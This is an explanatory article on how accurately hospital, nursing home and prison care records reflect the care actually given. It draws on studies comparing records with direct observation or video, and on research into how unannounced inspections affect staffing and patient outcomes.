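Hospitals also omit events when they report to outside bodies. Of the 94 captured events, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported five. One of the missing reports concerned a patient who died after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue. When HHS OIG followed up, the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had reported it. A regulator that counts only the reports it receives therefore misses events omitted at several stages.

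### Pressure ulcers on the skin and in the chart

A pressure ulcer is damage to skin and the tissue beneath it, usually from lying or sitting in one position for too long. Pressure ulcers are useful for checking care records because they last for days or weeks and an examiner can look for them directly.

Gunningberg and Ehrenberg (2004) made this check on 413 patients at a Swedish university hospital. Skin examinations found ulcers in 33.3% of the patients, while the electronic records showed them in 14.3%. The records therefore showed ulcers for at most 43% of the patients found to have them, or fewer if some patients with a recorded ulcer had none when examined.

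In early 2013, nurses examined 155 patients in five nursing homes in southern Norway and found ulcers in 33. The patients' records for the previous three months showed ulcers in a similar number, 38, but these included only 18 of the 33 (55%). The other 15 had no ulcer recorded. The records also listed ulcers for 20 patients on whom the nurses found none. Some of these ulcers had probably healed during the three months, so the mismatch is not good evidence of false entries.

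The Norwegian records were worse on prevention. The examiners found 59 patients lying on pressure-relieving mattresses, and the records mentioned the mattress for only 10 of them. They also found 44 patients with a pressure-relieving cushion in their chair, and the records mentioned the cushion for two.

These examinations were not unannounced. Patients or their representatives had consented beforehand, and in Norway the examiners were nurses from the homes, with two hours of training for the study. Staff who expected an examination could have updated the charts first, so ordinary records may be less complete than the ones checked here. The examiners may also have missed some ulcers or mistaken other red skin for early ones, and 20 of the 33 ulcers were at the mildest stage.

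### Symptoms that nurses knew about

When an event is missing from a care record, staff may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed it and not written it down. Voyer, McCusker and colleagues (2014), in *Nursing documentation in long-term care settings*, distinguished between these cases by asking the nurses. They studied delirium at seven institutions in Montreal and Quebec City. Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that can be the first sign of an infection or a heart attack.

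Each month, researchers asked the nurse most involved in a resident's care which of nine symptoms the resident had shown in the past seven days. Another researcher later searched the nursing notes for the same week. The notes contained 194 (7.6%) of the 2,536 symptoms that nurses had reported in 214 residents, even though the researcher accepted synonyms and entries by any nurse. Counting the word "confusion" as a match for any symptom raised the figure only to 15.7%.

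Information about these events came only from the homes' staff, so the study compares what nurses remembered with what they and their colleagues wrote. The study is useful because lack of awareness cannot explain the gap between the two. The nurses may have misremembered some symptoms, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

Excluding memory impairment and disorientation, which nurses might reasonably leave out of the notes, raises the overall share of symptom reports with a matching note only to about 10%. Nearly three-quarters of the residents had a diagnosis of dementia, and a nurse might see no reason to write every week that such a resident has a poor memory. Memory impairment was the most common symptom in the interviews, and only 2% of reports of it had a matching note. The notes contained 54% of reports of hyperactivity but only 1.9% of reports of inattention, which is much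 easier for a busy nurse to ignore.

### Ward rounds on video

On a surgical ward round, a team of doctors visits each patient and decides what to do next, while a junior doctor usually writes the notes. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 of these bedside visits at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversation with the patient's notes. A senior clinician first marked the points whose omission could directly affect the patient's progress or delay their discharge.

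There were 1,230 such points. The notes omitted 348 of them (28.3%) and recorded another 50 wrongly (4.1%). The paper's abstract says that 32.4% of important information "was omitted", but that figure includes the points recorded wrongly. The difference matters to patients because a nurse might ask about a missing instruction but would have less reason to question a wrong one. In one case, a doctor said to take out a urinary drain, and the note said that the catheter and drain should stay in.

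The camera was in plain view and everyone had agreed to it, so this was announced observation. If it made the doctors more careful, their usual notes would be worse than these. On the other hand, even a good note should leave out some of the repetition and passing remarks in a conversation. The researchers graded the points by importance to account for this, and the omission rate rose to 40.6% for minor ones.

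### Medication errors by three methods

Direct observation, chart review and incident reports can give very different counts of errors in the same medicines round. *Comparison of methods for detecting medication errors in 36 hospitals and skilled-nursing facilities* (Flynn, Barker and colleagues, 2002) applied all three to 2,556 doses in Colorado and Georgia. A pharmacist confirmed 457 errors. Observers detected 300 of them, chart reviewers detected 17, and incident reports accounted for one.

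Most of these errors were invisible in the chart. If a nurse gives the wrong tablet and signs for the right one, the chart agrees with the doctor's order. An auditor who looks for errors by reading charts will therefore miss nearly all of them, but the figure of 17 errors is not evidence that the charts omitted most doses. The observers missed about a third of the confirmed errors themselves. Observation also cost $4.82 a dose, against $0.63 for chart review, which helps explain why institutions rely on paperwork.

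*An observational study of medication administration errors in old-age psychiatric inpatients* (Haw, Stubbs and Dickens, 2007) repeated the comparison on two long-stay wards for older people at a British psychiatric hospital. A pharmacist watched nine nurses and found 369 errors in 1,423 opportunities for error. Chart review found 148, and there were no incident reports. Chart review did much better here than in the American study, probably because many of the errors were in the charting. In 87 cases a nurse gave a medicine but didn't record it, which can leave an empty box on the chart.

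The nurses could see the observers in both studies, so they may have taken more care than usual and made fewer errors. Even so, observers detected 669 errors across the two studies, and staff had formally reported only one. A manager who judged these wards by their incident reports would have thought that almost nothing went wrong. Many of the errors were minor, though, and few nurses would file a report because a tablet was late.

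### Why staff leave events out

The best-supported explanation is that staff do not think the event belongs in the record. In the 2012 hospital study, administrators gave this reason for 62% of all harm events, or nearly three-quarters of the unreported ones. Staff tended to connect incident reports with mistakes, so they often did not report harm when nobody had made an obvious error or when it was a known side effect. In the 2025 study, hospitals said that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Staff could not separate another 20% from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals gave these explanations about their own staff years later, and it is more comfortable for them to say that staff did not think an event counted than that staff forgot to report it.

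Comparing types of event gives some independent support. In the 2012 sample, hospital staff had reported every patient fall but only one of 17 catheter-related harms, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment and staff are trained to report it, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and may look like an ordinary part of being ill. The Quebec nurses likewise recorded agitation far more often than inattention.

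Unclear definitions make this worse. HHS OIG defined harm very broadly, as any undesirable outcome of care that the underlying disease did not cause, preventable or not (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). Many hospitals used narrower, varying definitions, so the same infection might be reportable at one hospital and not at the next. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 study had a list of events that staff must report. A hospital could have captured nearly every event its own rule covered and still done badly in these studies. This does not excuse the hospitals, because managers cannot learn from infections that their rules exclude, but clearer rules would be a better remedy than appeals to honesty.

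The evidence that heavy workloads explain the missing records is weak. In Quebec, the notes contained 9.4% of symptoms where each nurse had fewer than ten residents and 6.9% where each had 15 or more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Voyer and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small to detect an effect, and that even the lightest workloads in it were heavy. They also suggest that nurses pass on a lot of information by talking to each other at the end of a shift, which would keep the next nurse informed without anything being written down. Hospital administrators in 2012 suspected that staff didn't file reports because they were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it, but the administrators had no measurements to support this.

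Individual habits seem to matter too. Junior doctors correctly recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of the important points in Treloar and colleagues' videos, and their months of experience made no clear difference. The typical doctor wrote up only seven of the filmed visits, so chance and difficult patients may explain some of the range.

Penalties are the most worrying cause and the hardest to prove. A nursing home that reports a serious fall worsens its own published rate, and CMS plans to use the fall measure in setting payments. For-profit homes failed to report 45% of serious falls, compared with 33% for government homes, which fits a financial motive. But these homes differ in many other ways, and HHS OIG did not determine why homes failed to report. A better test would compare reporting by the same homes before and after the penalties change.

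Fear of penalties also cannot explain why staff left out so much that would have made them look good. The Norwegian homes had bought special mattresses and put patients on them, but staff did not record 49 of the 59. An auditor who suspects concealment could trace both falls and special mattresses in the same home. If staff left out both about equally often, poor record-keeping is the likelier explanation. If they recorded nearly every mattress but only half the falls, the auditor has much better grounds for asking who decided what to write down.

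## How often do care records report things that were not done?

Unsupported entries are common in the few kinds of care record that researchers have compared with recordings or observers' notes. In two American emergency departments, observers confirmed about half of the checkable examination entries in doctors' notes. In a Danish operating theatre, nurses ticked 89% of the items on a safety checklist, while video showed the team completing 47%. Some of the unconfirmed work happened out of the observers' sight or in a form they had decided not to count, so fewer entries were false than were unconfirmed.

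A single well-attested event can prove that a record left something out, but proving that an entry is unsupported takes more work. For example, to show that nobody looked in a patient's ears, an observer must have watched every moment when somebody might have done so.

### Emergency doctors' notes

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency physicians through 180 patient visits, ten per physician at each of two teaching hospitals. The physicians were fully licensed but still in specialist training. They had agreed to observers and audio recorders for what the researchers described as a time-and-motion study of how they questioned and examined patients, and learned only afterwards that the researchers were checking their notes.

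The researchers checked the physical examination and the review of systems, which lists the symptoms a doctor asked about, grouped into 14 body systems such as the skin. They used the recordings to determine which systems came up in conversation. Trained observers, most of them undergraduates, filled in a checklist as they watched the examinations. Whoever read the notes did not know what the observers had found.

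The team gave the physicians the benefit of the doubt. If a symptom could belong to more than one body system, they classified it in the way that counted the most systems in the recording and the fewest in the note. They also left out examination entries that observers could not check by watching, such as "respirations unlabored". Even so, the recordings confirmed only 755 of the 1,961 systems in the symptom reviews (38.5%), and the observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 checkable examination entries (53.2%).

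The figure for symptoms depends heavily on how one phrase is counted. In 97 of the 177 notes with a usable review, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, which the researchers took as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Among the systems that physicians listed individually, the recordings confirmed 707 of 1,304 (54.2%). The phrase added another 657 systems, of which the recordings confirmed 48 (7%).

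A physician who writes the phrase may mean only that the patient mentioned nothing else. Physicians who used it had discussed slightly more systems (a median of five) than those who listed every system (four), so it did not indicate a shorter interview. But it will badly mislead an insurer or a colleague who reads it as 14 separate enquiries.

Physicians' records were much more reliable for examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. The table shows how many examination entries were unsupported.

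| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When the examination matched the patient's complaint, 7 of 101 entries were unsupported (7%), compared with 75 of 155 (48%) when it did not. This is somewhat reassuring, since missing an ear examination does little harm to a patient with stomach pain. The four unsupported heart and lung examinations in patients with chest pain or breathlessness are more worrying than the 27 unsupported ear, nose and throat examinations in patients with abdominal or genitourinary problems.

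The table also suggests that examinations the observers missed probably don't explain the whole gap. The share of entries confirmed is roughly the share that are true multiplied by the share of examinations that observers notice. If observers noticed 90% of examinations, a confirmed share of 53% would mean that about 59% of entries were true. For every entry to be true, observers would have had to miss nearly half of all examinations, yet they confirmed 93% of those that matched the complaint. They may well have been worse at spotting a quick glance into the throat than a careful examination of a sore abdomen, but probably not that much worse.

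The observers could have missed examinations for other reasons. Berdahl and colleagues point out that a student observer might not recognise a manoeuvre that a doctor would, and that physicians may have seen patients when no observer was with them. The researchers also used the final version of each note, which a supervising physician had also signed, so some entries may describe what the supervisor found. Pairs of observers agreed on 96.8% of their findings in 53 patients, though both could have missed the same examination.

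On the other hand, the physicians may have examined patients more thoroughly than usual because they were being watched, which would make these notes more accurate than their ordinary ones. The researchers originally followed 12 physicians, but three withdrew their data over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose. Including their 60 visits could have moved the results in either direction.

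### Recordings of outpatient visits

Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. The actors carried hidden recorders, and the researchers compared the recordings with 105 notes. The notes included 181 findings that had not taken place (1.7 per note) and omitted 455 others (4.3 per note). Nine in ten notes had at least one error.

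Omissions were two and a half times as common as unsupported entries in these notes, which had many of both. The confirmed share of entries can't be calculated from these error counts without the number of correct entries.

A different team, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed real patients at VA clinics with everyone's consent. (Michael Weiner led this study, and Saul Weiner led the one with actors.) Nearly half of the notes from 49 visits contained something that reviewers could not find in the transcript. This figure is not directly comparable to the emergency department result because it is a share of notes, and a single unverifiable detail was enough for a note to be counted. The reviewers also worked from transcripts of what people said. If a doctor looked at a patient's ankles without comment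 and wrote that there was no swelling, the transcript would not confirm it.

Some comparisons have found very few unsupported entries. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* covers one study in which researchers checked records against audio recordings for advice about smoking. The records showed no advice for 99% of the visits where none was given, but they showed it for only 31% of the visits where it was given.

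Even when records are correct for 99% of visits without an event, the confirmed share of entries can be low if the event is rare. Suppose doctors give smoking advice in 100 of 1,000 visits, and the records capture 31% of it. The records would have 31 true entries and 9 unsupported ones from the other 900 visits, for a confirmed share of 78% (31 of 40). If doctors gave advice in only 20 of the 1,000 visits, the records would have about six true entries and ten unsupported ones, and the confirmed share would fall to about 39%. Auditors should therefore be careful about comparing confirmed shares between clinics that do different amounts of the work being recorded.

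### Ticks on a surgical checklist

Surgical teams in many countries use a World Health Organization checklist to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. They go through one part before the anaesthetic, one before the first cut and one before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021. A nurse on each team ticked the hospital's 28 items in the electronic record, while cameras and microphones captured what the team said and did. Staff and patients had agreed to the recording, though people may have been less conscious of the system because it had been in use for nearly a year.

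On average, the nurses ticked 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed the team doing 47%. The nurses recorded the last part of the checklist as done in 42 operations, but the video showed the team doing it in 36.

The scoring rule explains much of this gap. When scoring the videos, the researchers credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. Nurses ticked the check of the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the patient's blood, in 36 operations. Staff did check it, but the researchers credited the check in only one operation because nobody mentioned it aloud in the others. Teams counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they closed the wound, so the researchers credited the count in only 15 operations, compared with 42 ticks.

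A strict rule is reasonable for finding out whether teams use the checklist as intended, because the checklist exists partly to make them talk to each other. An early count can also miss a sponge that the surgeon uses afterwards. But a nurse who ticked "sponge count" after hearing the count did not make a false entry in the ordinary sense. It would be better to report separately whether the team did each task and whether they did it in the required way.

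Other ticks are harder to defend. The nurses ticked team introductions in 43 operations, but the video showed them in only three. Introductions cannot be made silently, although some teams may have made them earlier in the day. The pattern of ticks is also suspicious. In 31 operations, nurses ticked 12 of the 15 items in the first part every time. In the other 14, they never ticked five items, including antibiotics and expected blood loss. It looks as though some nurses ticked nearly everything by habit while others left the anaesthetic team's items blank.

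The nurses also left some completed checks unticked. The teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud in all 45 operations, but the nurses ticked it in only 39.

### Routine care in nursing homes

Much of the work in a nursing home, such as turning a resident in bed or helping someone to the toilet, leaves little trace an hour later. In *Accuracy of nursing home medical record information about care-process delivery*, Schnelle, Bates-Jensen and colleagues (2004) argued that charts of daily care may be so inaccurate that even well-meaning managers cannot use them to improve care. They attributed the inaccuracy largely to the gap between the care that regulations require and the money homes receive to provide it.

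Giving staff more work than fits in a shift could produce false entries. Suppose one care worker looks after ten residents for eight hours, and each resident needs turning and help with the toilet every two hours. If turning takes five minutes and the toilet ten, the work takes 10 × 4 × 15 = 600 minutes, but the shift has only 480. A chart that shows every task done must contain false entries. An auditor can work this out without watching anyone, but would need observation to find out which entries are false.

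A home in this position has little reason to make its charts more accurate, because accurate charts would show it was breaking the rules. Schnelle and colleagues add that inspectors judge homes largely by their charts, which rewards staff for recording care more than for giving it. In a later article, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Home Care and Medical-Record Accuracy*, Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons (2005) described the result as an "illusion of care consistent with regulations" that leaves homes less motivated to look for problems. They recommended direct observation, but thought the methods inspectors and homes were using fell short of scientific standards.

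Incentives plausibly explain why staff might sign for routine care they did not give, but we cannot tell from incentives alone how often this happens.

### Welfare checks in prisons

Prison staff in England make regular checks on prisoners at risk of suicide or self-harm, and log each check. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Independent investigation into the death of Mr Luke Ashcroft* (2026) covers a night in June 2020 in the segregation unit at Lincoln prison. Mr Ashcroft was having an acute psychotic episode, and staff were supposed to check on him five times an hour. The police later compared the log with CCTV footage from midnight to 7 a.m.

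Between midnight and 1 a.m., the officer on duty logged five checks and made two. A colleague then covered his break. Between 2 and 3 a.m. he logged five checks and approached the cell once, and for the next three hours he made one check an hour while logging four or five. From 6.00 to 6.50 he logged five and made two. Excluding the break, he made about eight checks and logged at least 27, so no more than 30% of the entries were confirmed.

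In the last entry, at 6.50, the officer wrote that Mr Ashcroft was standing and pacing around his cell. The footage shows that the officer had last checked at 6.36. At 6.54 an officer from the day shift found Mr Ashcroft unresponsive on the floor, and he died in hospital a week later. The day officer told the investigator that what he saw had confused him, because according to the log Mr Ashcroft had been fine minutes earlier.

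The Crown Prosecution Service notice *Former prison officer sentenced for falsifying records of welfare checks* reports that an officer made 15 of the 48 checks required over one night but logged all 48. He received a suspended prison sentence for misconduct in public office.

A similar case followed Mesut Olgun's death at Hewell prison in 2018. A support worker logged 33 overnight checks on him, but CCTV showed only 15, according to CPS's *Prison worker sentenced for misconduct in public office after misreporting welfare checks* (2024). The worker also received a suspended sentence. At the inquest, which ended in December 2025, the jury found that he had failed to make most of the 36 checks required that night, apparently three more than he had logged, according to the coroner's report in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mesut Olgun*.

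Nobody knows how often care records report things that were not done. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Death of Mr Michael Pugh* (2025) concluded that staff on one wing of Swaleside prison had falsified checks in more than one case, but that the problem did not extend across the whole prison. The Independent's *Prison staff fake checks on suicidal inmates as deaths soar, watchdog warns* reports that the Ombudsman has also warned of "widespread falsification" of such records. But these investigations begin with a death, and a death may be more likely when staff skip their checks. Comparing logs with footage from randomly chosen nights would give a much better estimate.

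### Why staff write unsupported entries

Prefilled text is probably the most common innocent reason that doctors' notes report things that were not done. A template can insert a full set of examination findings, and the doctor then has to delete those for any examination that did not happen. A tired doctor who would probably omit something when starting from a blank page is likely to leave a false finding in a template, so templates can make notes more complete but less accurate. Michael Weiner and colleagues think templates probably contributed to the unverifiable details in the notes they studied.

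The results from the emergency departments fit this explanation, because doctors have little reason to check a prefilled line about the ears of a patient with stomach pain. Berdahl and colleagues could not test the explanation because they did not measure how much of the text came from templates. Nearly all visits at one hospital had a scribe, an assistant who writes the notes, and none at the other did. This made little difference to the share of examination entries that observers confirmed, which was 53.6% in notes with scribes and 52.8% in those without.

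Copying an old note causes a similar problem. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a commentary on AHRQ PSNet, an American government patient-safety site, warns that copied notes can include examination findings that the doctor may not have observed. Such a finding may have been true when it was first recorded, which makes it harder to spot than an invented one. *If it wasn't done, don't chart it* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes notes of 18 to 20 pages for fairly minor problems. Few colleagues will check a note that long line by line.

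Doctors and hospitals have a financial reason to tolerate these errors. CMS has tied payment to the contents of doctors' notes since 1995, so a note that lists more body systems can justify a larger bill. Saul Weiner and colleagues compared the billing level that each note supported with the level that the recording of the visit supported. The note supported a higher level in 21 visits and a lower one in four. The notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, one of the higher levels, but the recordings supported only 23.

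The errors favour higher bills more strongly than random errors should. This could reflect a financial motive, but templates also add findings, which raises bills even when the doctor isn't thinking about money. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure mattered, and each physician's notes were about equally accurate at both. This suggests that habit matters more than the local employer, though it cannot rule out an effect of national payment rules, which applied at both hospitals. The researchers still recommend that insurers stop rewarding long notes, which seems sensible whether the errors come from financial motives or templates.

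The timing of an entry can also make it wrong. If a nurse ticks a checklist item before the team has done it, an interruption can leave the item recorded but not done. The Danish records did not include the time each item took place, so they can't show how often this happened. A doctor who writes a note late must reconstruct the visit from memory and may fill the gaps with what they usually do. Michael Weiner and colleagues compared the quality of 11 clinicians' notes with how often each clinician finished them within 24 hours. They saw no clear pattern, but 11 clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion.

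A late entry can also be honest. The psychiatrist who assessed Mr Ashcroft at midday on 23 June said that his original entry had failed to save. He entered it again just after 9 a.m. the next day, when Mr Ashcroft was already in hospital. Someone who saw only the time of the entry might suspect he wrote it to protect himself.

### What it takes to show intent

The officer at Lincoln told the police that he did not always need to look into the cell, because he knew Mr Ashcroft was alive as long as he could hear him shouting or banging. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman called this a worrying misunderstanding of what the checks were for. The officer might have argued that he believed his entries if the log had said only "alive", but he wrote that Mr Ashcroft was pacing around the cell at a time when the footage shows that the officer had not gone to look.

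This case was much clearer than the doctors' notes for several reasons. The log required a new description at each check, so the officer could not blame a template. The camera covered the whole period, and hour after hour he logged far more checks than he made. The police could also ask him for an explanation and test it against the footage.

Nobody established whether the emergency physicians knew that their notes contained unsupported text. A physician might have invented an ear examination, overlooked a prefilled line, or looked in the patient's ears while the observer was outside, and each would produce the same mismatch. Berdahl and colleagues conclude only that some notes may not accurately represent what physicians did, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

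An auditor who needs to know more could start with the software's editing history, if there is one, which may show whether the doctor typed the finding, accepted it from a template or copied it from an earlier visit. A specific typed finding, such as redness in the left ear, is harder to explain as an oversight than a standard line. The auditor could also check whether the same doctor's unsupported entries cluster where they raise the bill, which would suggest fraud more than carelessness.

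## What difference does it make that the audit is unannounced?

An unannounced visit lets the auditor see how staff behave on an ordinary day and inspect the record before anyone can fill its gaps. Advance notice can prevent both, though one more easily than the other.

If the manager of the care home in the evening-shift example had known the audit date a week ahead, she could have put an extra nurse on the medicines round, and the observers would have seen better care than usual. She could also have signed every empty box in the previous month's charts. Arranging an extra nurse takes days, but signing a box takes seconds, so an hour's notice might spoil a check of old charts while hardly affecting the care that observers see.

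If the audit covers only past events, surprise matters only for protecting the record, because nobody can change how a nurse gave medicines last month. Sometimes surprise isn't needed even for that, as when HHS OIG compared hospital bills with fall reports that nursing homes had already submitted.

Civil Beat (2015) reported that a care home operator in Hawaii learned in May that the state would inspect her home on a Wednesday in November, which she considered fair warning to prepare medication schedules, background checks, resuscitation certificates and tuberculosis clearances. A certificate renewed just in time for an inspection is just as valid as any other, but a medicines chart that staff complete for the inspector no longer shows how they usually keep it.

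Most research on unannounced checks concerns behaviour. The studies below measured staffing, deaths, hand washing or compliance with standards, and none tested whether advance notice changes how closely a record matches what observers saw.

### Unannounced but predictable inspections

It is illegal to warn an American nursing home of the date of its standard inspection, but the home can guess it fairly well. State agencies must inspect each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The weekly chance of an inspection stayed close to zero for about 35 weeks and then rose steeply.

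The researchers combined nine measures into an index of each home's effort. Seven described staffing, such as nursing hours per resident and weekend hours. The other two were the share of residents not physically restrained and the share not given antipsychotic drugs. Effort jumped during an inspection and stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks, when inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It then levelled off, and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Homes increased their effort sooner in states with shorter gaps between inspections, which suggests they were responding to the risk of a visit.

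Deaths followed the same cycle, with patients more likely to die in the middle months, when effort was low. A rise in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Survival predicted from patients' age, illnesses and earlier hospital stays barely changed over the cycle, so homes did not seem to be admitting healthier people before inspections. Other differences could still have contributed to the lower mortality, and the index cannot show which part of the extra effort kept people alive.

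These findings matter for the first purpose of surprise, which is to see ordinary behaviour. Even if nobody at the home knows the inspection date in advance, an inspector who arrives in week 50 will probably see better care than one who arrives in week 25.

### What random timing might achieve

Gandhi and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if homes could not guess when inspectors would come. Each week, a home in the model chooses how much effort to make, knowing only the chance of an inspection. Effort costs money, and each further increase costs more than the last. Sudden changes cost extra, since the home may have to recruit staff or pay overtime. If inspectors come, the number of violations they find depends partly on the home's recent effort, *s*, which the model updates every week:

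*s* this week = 0.75 × effort this week + 0.25 × *s* last week

The researchers estimated these weights from data on effort and inspection results. Under these weights, effort from four weeks ago makes up only about 0.3% of *s*. A home therefore gains very little from working hard in week 25 for an inspection that will probably come in week 50, and it saves money by waiting.

Spreading the risk of inspection evenly over the year produces more total effort than concentrating it in some weeks, because a small initial risk raises effort more than later increases of the same size. For example, if effort equals the square root of the weekly risk in per cent, a steady risk of 2% produces effort of 1.41 every week. With about the same number of visits, a risk of 0% in half the weeks and 4% in the other half produces effort of 0 and 2, which averages 1.

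The table shows the model's estimates for three ways of timing inspections, each with about one visit every 53 weeks.

| Timing | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date that homes know | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Random timing of inspections would save 92 more lives a year than current timing, a 10% increase in the number of lives inspections save. The model predicts about the same benefit from inspecting 10% more often, which would cost more.

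Random timing would leave the regulator with less information about homes' quality, because some homes would wait a long time for their next inspection and their old results would go out of date. The share of the variation in quality that the regulator can account for in an average week would fall by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.7%.

The long waits could be a bigger obstacle than you would expect from the 2.7% figure. If every home had a 1-in-53 chance of inspection each week, about 29% of the gaps between inspections would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, or about 65 weeks, since (52/53)^65 ≈ 0.29. Congress would have to relax the limit, or agencies would have to visit every home by the deadline and accept a smaller benefit.

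The estimate of 92 lives has a narrow 95% confidence interval, 88 to 96, but this covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, and the model itself may be wrong. Homes have always had a rough idea of when to expect inspectors, so nobody has observed how they would behave if they couldn't predict inspections.

### What happens when inspectors arrive

In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) examined staffing around inspections at more than 15,000 nursing homes. They compared each home with itself on other days, adjusting for the year, month and day of the week. Total staff hours peaked at 5.9% above normal on the day before the inspection ended, with nurses' hours up 8.0% and nurse assistants' up 3.4%. On the day after the inspection, hours were back to normal or slightly below.

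Homes also admitted 9% fewer people on the peak day. The number of residents they sent away who returned within two weeks rose by 4%. Both changes left more staff for each remaining resident.

Some of the extra staffing may have an innocent purpose. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call people in to help the inspectors, who tour the building and interview residents. Homes also need someone to cover for nurses while they answer questions. The extra work of an inspection is a less convincing explanation for sending residents away.

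The two teams interpret the evidence on tip-offs slightly differently. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the inspections' start dates through a freedom-of-information request and found that staffing rose only after inspectors arrived. Chen and Dillender used end dates because their contact at CMS told them that the reported start dates were unreliable and that inspections sometimes began later. Chen and Dillender think some homes may have prepared in advance, partly because changes such as vaccinations peaked before staffing did. If some reported start dates are too early, a home that was warned a day ahead could appear to have reacted only when inspectors arrived. It seems unlikely, though, that many homes were told the exact date months ahead, since homes did slightly worse when inspectors came earlier in the cycle than usual.

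If staffing improves only for the inspection, the home's rating will be too high. The rating could still distinguish better homes from worse ones, and Chen and Dillender tested this using deaths within 90 days. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading if sicker patients went to particular homes. Since patients tend to choose a home nearby, the researchers used the distances from each patient's address to the nearest above-median home and the nearest below-median home, as ranked by rating. They estimated that staying in a higher-rated home reduced the risk of death by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2%.

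Ratings explained only 10.3% of the variation in homes' effects on mortality, so they are a useful but weak guide. They predicted deaths better among homes whose staffing changed less during inspections.

Record audits could face the same problem. If observers' presence made every home's charts ten percentage points more complete, the figures would be too high but the ranking would be right. If the worst homes improved most, the measured differences between homes would shrink. The second possibility is a concern because Chen and Dillender found larger staffing increases at homes with poor previous ratings.

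Hospitals also seem to change their behaviour once inspectors arrive, even when the inspection is unannounced. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for Australia's health care safety commission, describes research by Barnett and colleagues on 1,984 American hospitals. Patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection had somewhat lower mortality than those admitted in the weeks before and after.

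### Why the nursing home studies needed payroll data

Inspection reports cannot show how staffing changes after inspectors leave a home. Both teams measured these changes with the Payroll-Based Journal, a federal database of the hours each type of staff worked each day. Homes typically submit the data automatically from their payroll software. CMS audits the submissions and gives homes that send false figures the lowest staffing rating.

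The homes supply the journal, so it is not fully independent. However, a home that exaggerated its hours by the same amount every day would not create a rise and fall around inspections. To do that, it would have to exaggerate more around inspections than at other times. Gandhi and colleagues also used dates of death from Medicare, which homes do not control.

Payroll data can show that a nurse was at work, but not what she did or whether she signed for it truthfully. Neither study can show whether medicines charts are more accurate in week 50 than in week 25. To find out, auditors would need to compare charts with observed doses at different points between inspections.

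### Trials that found little difference

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a Danish trial, is the best direct test of the effect of advance notice. Surveyors visited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals. Each hospital received a date for a meeting with its managers and expected surveyors to inspect the wards over the two days before it. The surveyors did so at 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and arrived about three months early at the other 12.

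The surveyors made 16,202 ratings on 113 indicators of organisation, care and patient safety. They judged the hospital fully compliant in 96.5% of ratings with notice and 96.0% without. After allowing for differences between the indicators, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower without notice. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

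This result rules out the doubling of failures, from 5% to 10%, that the researchers expected, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Failures made up 3.5% of ratings at the hospitals with notice, so another 2.5 points would be an increase of about 70%.

The hospitals with notice also had little reason to use it. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen not to prepare. American nursing homes, by contrast, face fines and public ratings. Danish managers who did prepare could have improved either care or paperwork, so the trial tested both purposes of surprise together.

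Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three earlier studies on the question. They then had Dutch nursing homes inspected without notice and later with notice. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but gave inspectors a better understanding of the care.

The order of the visits makes this comparison hard to interpret. Homes could have fixed problems after the first visit, which would make the unannounced inspections look more effective. But inspectors who already knew a home might have looked in the same places again, which would hide a difference.

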